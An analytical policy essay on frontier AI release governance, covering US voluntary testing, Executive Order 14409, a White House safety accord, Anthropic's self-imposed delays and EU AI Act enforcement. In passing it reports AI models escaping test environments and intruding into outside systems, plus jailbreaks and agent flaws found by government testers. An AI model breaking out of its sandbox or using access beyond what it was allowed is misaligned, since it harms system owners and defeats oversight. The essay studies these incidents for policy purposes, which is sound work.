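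One step in Ball and Frazier's argument looks shaky. To open the fund, the director must find that a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. They argue convincingly that mass release of a model like Mythos would be significant. It is harder to say whether a general rise in danger, with no known attacker or target, is also specific, and they don't discuss it. Congress could settle the point with a short amendment.

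Proponents of this view think developers would cooperate out of self-interest. They give the example of a laboratory that releases a strong cyber model days before an election. If anything then went wrong with the count, politicians would blame the model, and a company that had skipped federal testing would have no good answer. Cooperation might also help the industry avoid mandatory rules. Both motives are weaker for a company that has little reputation to lose or is beyond the US government's reach, such as a Chinese developer that publishes its model's parameters.

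### How a voluntary test works

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. The Commerce Department calls the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements memoranda of understanding, so a company that withholds a model from testing may be breaking a promise but not a licensing law.

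Next, the developer gives the testers access to an unreleased model. They can use the version meant for customers to test how well the safeguards hold, but they need a version without safeguards to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or a customer with a perfect jailbreak. OpenAI has voluntarily given the British AISI both unreleased prototypes and versions trained to answer every request.

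The testers then assess the model in several domains. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they examined its abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, and separately tried to break its safeguards. They test AI development because a model that can do research could speed up the development of its successors. AISI later found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Ball and Frazier estimate would take a human 20 hours.

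Finally, the testers report to the developer, ideally with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce each fault. The developer can fix the faults, limit who gets the model, argue that the testers are wrong, or do nothing. It also decides how much to publish in its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. As Transformer notes, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

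AISI has no power to block a release either. It is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models, researches safeguards, advises ministers, informs regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a two-year loan, so AISI's budget would be a little under $90 million. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. British testers can therefore get a worrying result to the prime minister quickly, though the prime minister would then have to persuade the developer to act on it.

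### What the tests have changed

In the clearest public example, OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a way around the product's AI safeguards could take over machines the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some led to engineering fixes or retrained classifiers. Anthropic wrote the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response because a patch would have left similar weaknesses.

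The 2026 system cards contain similar findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. CAISI may also have found some, because a system card includes only what the company chose to publish. But the British institute has been useful to American companies that it has no power over.

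In all these cases, the developer strengthened a safeguard and the product stayed on sale or went on to release. The stronger safeguards are a real gain, and a regulator might have achieved no more. But the developers had good reason to agree, since the fixes cost little compared with a scandal. Voluntary testing is harder to make work when following the tester's advice would cost the company a quarter's revenue, and these cases don't show how a developer would respond then.

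Early testing does not catch everything either. Both governments tested Fable 5 and missed the narrow bypass that Amazon's researchers then found. A government office with a veto would have relied on the same tests and would probably have cleared the model too.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short agreement that makes this view close to official American policy. The phrase "super intelligence" in the agreement's title is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence, and doesn't imply that the agreement covers only some future, more powerful kind.

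*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) details the agreement's four layers of control. A company should monitor each frontier model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and after deployment, and make sure the model doesn't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company acts on them.

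Staff, auditors and directors therefore do all the checking. In Mascellino's account, none of them reports results to a public official. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could in time grow into a self-regulatory organisation for the industry. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

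The accord's predecessor has a discouraging record. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Five of the accord's six signatories (all but xAI) had joined that earlier effort. By September 2026, Anthropic had nonetheless reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

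OpenAI's case is a particular problem for the argument that developers know best. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company had the knowledge but its decision-makers didn't use it. A board committee that hears directly from auditors is a sensible remedy for this failure, though it would work better if people outside the company could find out whether the committee had met.

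Two signatories presented the accord as only a first step. Amodei called it "a start", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used similar words. The president's adviser David Sacks, who did not sign it, was more satisfied and presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, however, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

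If no official can block a release, the courts become the main check on a careless developer. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability and regulation, and an end to the race between developers, would reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But lawyers can't yet be sure which laws cover an intrusion that no human ordered, and damages awarded years later would be little help to a hospital that had lost its records. This view would be stronger if voluntary testing came with clear rules on who pays for harm.

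### Japan, India and Germany

Several other governments coordinate and advise but have no power to block releases. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, led by the prime minister and including every other minister. The cabinet adopted the first national AI plan under the act in December 2025. When an AI system harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance or advice. The act obliges companies to cooperate but sets no penalty for refusing, so ministries rely on persuasion and any powers they have under older laws. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes guidance on evaluating models.

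India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 also rely on existing law. The electronics and IT ministry recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise the group, and a central role for the country's AI Safety Institute in testing and research. The guidelines are not binding, and their drafters saw no need yet for a separate AI law. Germany's new institute similarly coordinates and advises. Giving it the power to block releases would in any case be hard to reconcile with EU law, which makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.

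These arrangements cost little and give a prime minister one place to ask how a new model could affect banks or power stations. But they depend heavily on decisions made in other countries. None of the three countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so their officials will probably learn of a dangerous model later than officials in Washington or London, and have less leverage when they ask for a delay.

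### What developers have decided alone

If developers are to decide, their record of restraint matters. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April was the best-known example of this restraint until the end of November, when the company announced several more steps at once.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to tighten security and improve the model's alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails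 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days initially, much longer than in the company's own experiment.

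The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This is probably in part because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the delayed model can include six more weeks of improvements. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. They also measure only delay, so they wouldn't include the benefit if Anthropic used the six weeks to make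 its model's weights harder to steal.

Häggström (2026) was less patient with the company in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, and investors did not punish it for waiting. Rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company had spread over the same weekend, so it is hard to tell whether the rise means that restraint costs companies less than they fear.

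### Whether competitors would follow

All these steps bind only Anthropic. A rival that trains through the winter could release an equally strong model in January, with weaker safeguards, and take the customers. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. A company's delay can therefore protect the public only until its nearest rival releases a similar model. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

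Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practice spreads, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

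Some evidence beyond Amodei's own account supports this. Two days after his first essay in September called for slower progress, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call. The accord's outside auditors also resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had committed to earlier, though an auditor who visits sees less than one who works in the building. However, a rival gives up little by copying an audit but may lose the lead if it delays a model, and Anthropic's delay is too recent to show whether others will match it.

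Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the bargain is a good one even when it works. Amodei concedes that a company influences its rivals most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. So Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. If Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, the public gets too little protection in return for faster AI development.

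Government could help developers slow down together without holding a veto. Rivals that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, but Ball and Frazier mention that the Defense Production Act lets the government set up voluntary arrangements that might otherwise break that law. They don't suggest using the Act to coordinate delays, and such an arrangement would cover only the companies that chose to join.

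Amodei no longer thinks voluntary restraint is enough. In his November essay, he calls for mandatory testing and for government to have the power to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects many of the judgments made under such a power to be disputed, because the science of measuring these risks is immature. He would still rather give the power to government than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

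## The view that security agencies and the head of government should decide

People who want government to have the power to block a model disagree about which part of government should hold it. Some would give it to the agencies that track foreign spies and hackers, and have the president or prime minister settle disputes between them. The United States has moved towards this arrangement. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 put the NSA Director in charge of the cyber threshold for frontier models, and in October, President Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new task force on AI.

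### What these offices have that others lack

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing what attackers can already do. Suppose testers find that a model can break into a common kind of hospital server. Releasing the model gives hostile governments little if they can already do this, but it may give them the missing step if they have been trying and failing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it has the best chance of knowing which is the case. It often can't explain its answer to the developer, because a hostile government that learned what the NSA knew might work out how the agency found out.

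That is a strong reason to listen to the NSA, but a weaker one to let it decide. A civilian regulator can employ people with security clearances, and Britain's AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre without being part of an intelligence agency. The NSA's advantage also shrinks outside cybersecurity. Intercepted messages may show which networks a foreign service is attacking but reveal little about whether a model will deceive its developer.

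Security officials can also act fast. On 12 June, senior officials met in the morning and Fable 5 was offline by about ten that night. Few regulators could have arranged a hearing by then, and an attacker with a working jailbreak would have used it in the meantime. But most releases aren't emergencies. Developers usually know their release dates weeks ahead, so a regulator has time to decide. The head of government could keep a separate power to stop a model for a few days in a crisis.

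The argument that the head of government should decide because they outrank ministers is harder to answer. A finance ministry worries about banks, a trade ministry about exports, and a defence ministry wants the strongest models for its own use. No minister can overrule another, so the head of government has to settle their disagreements. Unlike an intelligence chief or a regulator, the head of government also faces voters or answers to a parliament. There is a good democratic argument for having an elected leader make decisions that could expose hospitals to attack or lose the country its lead in AI. But voters can only judge decisions they hear about, and intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret.

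### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 1 of the order promises not to stifle the AI industry with "overly burdensome regulation" and warns that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

Section 2 mostly concerns the security of the government's own computers. It gives agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of military, intelligence and civilian networks, and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These provisions give the government a part in distributing the strongest models, but they don't restrict developers.

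Section 3 covers the models themselves. Within 60 days, agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of standard tests of how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. In the same period, they must design a framework through which developers can voluntarily work with the government before a release. The table, based on the White House text, shows who does what.

| Task | Who does it or decides | Who else has a say |
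|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST; other agencies as appropriate |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA Director | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the CISA Director; others from the Department of War as appropriate |
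| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments that develop the tests | The same offices that advise on the tests |
| Determine whether a particular model meets the threshold | "The Federal Government", at the developer's request | Nobody named |
| Give the government early access | The developer, if it chooses | Nobody named |
| Select trusted partners for early access | The developer and "the Federal Government" together | Nobody named |
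| Permit or block a release | Nobody; section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing | Not applicable |

The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's role a significant institutional choice, since NIST, a civilian body, could have made the final decision on the threshold instead. The departments that the NSA Director must consult about the threshold don't include Commerce, although its testing centre, CAISI, has evaluated dozens of models. The Director may still ask CAISI for advice, and Commerce has a say in designing the tests.

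The order is also vague about who applies the threshold. It makes the NSA Director responsible for "such a determination" immediately after a sentence about where the threshold lies. This most naturally means that the Director sets the threshold, and someone else might decide which models exceed it. If a developer believes its model is just below the threshold and CISA believes it is just above, the order doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement.

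Specialists also disagree on who leads the work. Ropes & Gray describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the NSA as the lead agency for the tests and the Treasury as the lead for the framework. The order names three departments and puts none of them in charge.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 contains clauses found in most executive orders, two of which matter here. One preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the other prevents the order from creating any right that someone could enforce in court against the government.

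### What the 30 days count back from

Under the order, the government can get access to a model for up to 30 days before developers plan to release it "to other trusted partners". These might be banks, utilities or security firms that get the model early to repair their systems. Many reports say only that the access comes before the model's release, which readers will naturally take to mean its public release. The Congressional Research Service quotes the clause correctly but later describes the window as a chance to probe models before public release, without mentioning the partners.

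If a developer gives its partners the model 30 days before the public gets it, the government could have it 60 days before the public. GPT-5.6 followed roughly this pattern in June, before the framework existed. Officials saw the model about a month before the first companies did and about six weeks before the public.

However, the clause doesn't guarantee even a short delay. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days. The order also sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's, so a company could release the model to the public a day after giving it to partners. A developer with no partner programme has no date to count back from. Officials who want more time would have to persuade the company to grant it.

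Helping to choose the partners may give the government more influence than the 30 days do. A bank that gets a strong cyber model a month early can find its own security flaws before attackers do, while a competing bank has to wait. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework could create a tiered system in which some companies get preferential access to the best models. Officials have good reason to be involved, because they may know that a proposed partner has links to a foreign intelligence service. But the order gives them no criteria for choosing between two harmless applicants.

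### How the May draft became the June order

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he reportedly did so because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version in private.

BGR found two notable changes between the draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the trusted partners received it. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some people in industry had wanted 14. The draft also had the agencies consult the Director of NIST directly, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary through the Director, which gives a cabinet member a formal but only consultative role.

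Otherwise the two versions were largely the same, according to Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance. He thinks Sacks may have succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger dispute, because the government still sets the standard for a covered model and still helps select the partners. Industry also still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

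The episode slightly weakens the argument from rank. A president can end a dispute between departments, but one adviser who reaches the president at the right moment can reopen it. Several departments had prepared the May draft for signature, and Sacks held no government office that required anyone to consult him. He may have been right that 90 days was too long, but a developer or a hospital with an equally good argument would have had no way to make it.

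### The framework of August

The agencies missed the 1 August deadline but completed the framework that month. Most of its design is secret. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the process could still influence how companies develop advanced AI. The order required the framework to let developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access under rules protecting the developers' secrets, and help choose trusted partners.

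*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages the government's voluntary model reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had privately encouraged these reviews. Curi doesn't specify how far the reviews follow the August framework and how far they continue CAISI's older testing agreements.

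Either way, the Commerce Department now deals with the developers, although the order only told others to consult it. That may be sensible, because Commerce has the testers and existing agreements with the companies, and a foreign developer may be more willing to give an unreleased model to a standards office than to an American spy agency. Ropes & Gray expects the NSA's role to cause concern in other countries and perhaps to push American and foreign AI companies apart.

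But the arrangement separates the office that knows the most about attackers from the one that knows the most about the model. If Commerce's testers think a model's safeguards are good enough and the NSA disagrees, no published rule determines which prevails. Funding is another weakness, as the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will get.

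### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October and gave it the task of coordinating the federal government's work on AI and its contacts with companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reported that an executive order from the same week, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", mainly replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The order is not the Force's founding document. The Force formally adopted a charter at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

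Early reports differed on who belonged to the task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named only Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its heads. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vance and Bessent as members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) instead listed Clayton and Ferguson with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. That list matches the leadership in Trump's post, though Vance and Bessent could still be members without being leaders. Later reports differed on the leaders' titles. Curi calls Kupor a co-chair, while The Next Web describes Clayton as the chair and the other three as vice chairs.

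The four leaders report to Trump and Wiles, so disputes can quickly reach the president. But the four do not include the NSA Director, who sets the threshold, or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letters and whose department reviews the models. The Force can easily get the NSA's advice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and the NSA is part of Michael's department. It has no similar link to Commerce.

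The day after the announcement, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. The first meeting made the Force's work clearer but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House set up the Force for 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

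Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, whose work includes a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on the risks of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models. Sacks will lead that study.

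The study fills a gap in Executive Order 14409, which defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Choosing Sacks to lead the study is riskier, because he has opposed restrictions on frontier models. If he found little danger, few of the people who are worried would be persuaded, though his record would also make a finding of serious danger hard to dismiss as alarmism.

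### What the Force had produced by December

On 3 December, the Force met the accord's signatories and agreed dates for several of their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in September's reports). By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

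The signatories also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The September accord had no dates, and having them now lets outsiders ask whether each company has hired its auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The Force's 120 days end 12 days after the board reviews are due, so Clayton may have to advise the president before any auditor has reported.

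So far, the Force has not made any public risk determination, release decision or mitigation order. An intelligence chief leads it, but it has mainly produced a timetable for companies to check themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own organisation to set safety and security standards. In practice, the United States has put security officials in charge of coordinating policy while leaving most decisions about models with developers.

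Kupor and other officials told Curi that self-policing has legal force because outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious implications under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. A director who knows about a dangerous fault and lets the company mislead investors could end up in court. That gives directors a reason to read the audit, but it protects investors more directly than it protects hospitals. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. Either agency would need to show that a company had broken an existing law, and releasing a model too early may not break one.

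### Long lists of advisers and no right to appeal

Section 3 of the order names ten offices that must help design the tests and the framework, and adds "other agencies, as appropriate". Each has a plausible reason to be included. For example, the Treasury knows about banks, CISA knows about power and water companies, and NIST knows about measurement. But a company may find it hard to tell which of the ten it needs to satisfy. Involving this many offices probably also slows the work, although nobody has shown that it caused the missed August deadline.

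The clause that rules out enforceable rights makes the uncertainty worse. A developer can't use the order to challenge a finding that its model is covered, and a hospital can't use it to contest its exclusion from the list of trusted partners. Even the promise in section 3(c) gives limited protection, because it means only that section 3 doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and section 5 leaves agencies' other powers untouched. So Lutnick's letter, which used export-control law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, didn't contradict the order's text. Companies can still sue under other laws, as an Anthropic customer has done over the letter.

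A voluntary scheme may need an appeals process even though dissatisfied companies can leave, because leaving could expose them to legal risk. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a responsible company. A developer that stayed out might then look negligent if its model caused harm, even though no law had required it to take part.

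Security agencies also have interests of their own. On 5 June, Trump issued a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA therefore helps judge models that its own staff may want to use. It could be too lenient with a useful model, or restrict one to a small group for longer than public safety requires. There is no public evidence that it has done either. Early access also concentrates sensitive details about unreleased models in government systems, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could attract attackers.

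### Whether overlap is a safeguard

By December, a developer with a powerful new model could have reason to talk to the NSA about the threshold, Commerce about testing, the Treasury's clearinghouse about software flaws and Clayton's working group about the accord. Cairncross advises the NSA Director on the threshold, represents the Chief of Staff in designing the framework and helps run the accord group. His office was also one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

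These officials also disagree about their aims. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that it will slow development or reduce competition. Kupor thinks it is fine that people have different views. He also suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

Defenders of overlap argue that it lets agencies check each other. In June, CAISI and the NSA both reportedly judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, and agreement between two agencies is more convincing than one office's opinion. Amazon also took its warning to the Treasury. If Commerce had been the only place to report a danger and its staff had dismissed the warning, other officials might never have heard about it. A president who gets conflicting advice from a cautious Treasury and a sceptical Pentagon may also decide better than one who hears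 only from one agency with its own agenda.

This is a good argument for having several advisers, but someone must still decide when they disagree. For the threshold, the order gives that decision to the NSA Director, after at least three other officials give their views. It does not name a final decision-maker for classifying individual models or choosing trusted partners. Trump could amend the order to name one official for each task and require that official to consult the others. This would not need an act of Congress as long as the scheme stayed voluntary, but a power to block releases would require one.

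## The view that a regulator should enforce duties set in law

Some governments want the legislature to set duties for all frontier model developers and a permanent regulator to enforce them. A developer could release a model without asking permission, but would face sanctions if it had neglected its duties. The EU regulates toys in much the same way. Toymakers check their own products against safety requirements set in law and sell them without an official's permission, but inspectors can order a toy off the shelves if it proves dangerous.

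The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law of this kind. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a lighter version. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, whereas China requires many AI providers to file with officials before they offer a service to the public.

### Why fixed duties might work better than case-by-case decisions

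Legislators who write a duty usually don't know which company will breach it first, so they can't easily aim it at a company they dislike. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June, he knew which company it would affect, and the White House already distrusted that company. Writing a law also forces politicians to argue in public about how much risk hospitals and banks should bear.

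Letting developers release models without prior approval also has advantages. An approval office delays every model, including harmless ones, while a regulator that enforces legal duties interrupts only the models it has reason to worry about. A release goes ahead unless officials stop it, and to do that they need grounds they can defend in court.

A permanent regulator also sees the safety work of every developer. If five companies keep their models' weights on isolated computers and a sixth doesn't, the regulator can require the sixth to explain why. Britain's AISI might notice the same difference, but the company could ignore its questions.

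The main weakness is that regulators tend to impose sanctions after the harm has happened. For a large developer of general-purpose models, the highest fine under the AI Act's rules on those models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about eleven days' sales. A developer could decide that beating a rival to market is worth the risk of a fine. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, but only if companies believe the regulator would use it.

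### Which models the AI Act covers and what developers must do

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

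A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less dangerous than the computing figure suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also give the same classification to an equally capable model below the threshold, which matters because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power.

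Article 55 sets four further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU as a whole. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. After the release of Mythos Preview, Just Security objected that neither the Act nor its compliance guidance sets a standard for how far a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The guidance is a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not signed. Companies that sign set their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit not to release a model that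 doesn't meet them.

The developer judges the risk first and decides whether to release the model, and the regulator can disagree afterwards. Lawmakers had a good reason to leave the standard open. If they had fixed a maximum score on a cyber test in 2024, most frontier models of 2026 would probably exceed it. But an open standard weakens the democratic argument for this view, because the legislature has decided only that developers must reduce serious risks and has left the difficult judgment to them and the Commission.

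### How the Commission can intervene

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the enforcement work. The table shows the steps the Commission can take against a model with systemic risk. It can skip some of them, and no step leads automatically to the next.

| Step | Who acts | Condition in the Act | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None announced |
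| Request for information | Commission | The information is necessary for checking compliance, or the panel needs it for its tasks | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluation of the model | AI Office, which may use independent experts | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | None announced |
| Order to reduce a risk | Commission | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None announced |
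| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine | Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | None announced |

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. Most work in universities and serve in a personal capacity. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October on models that had escaped their developers' control. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, but the Commission does not have to act on it.

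The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request for information to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

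*Article 93* gives the European Commission the strongest powers. They are worded as requests, but a developer that refuses one can face a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

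The article lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to ordinary general-purpose models, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties for the most dangerous ones. If a developer has tested such a model poorly, the Commission can fine the developer, evaluate the model and then require mitigation, or restrict the model. It can't use the simplest remedy, telling the developer to do the tests properly, unless it fits that instruction under one of its other powers.

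The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for withholding information or access as for breaching the safety duties, although Christoph gives the ceiling for withholding as 1%. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

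### Which powers apply and how the Commission has used them

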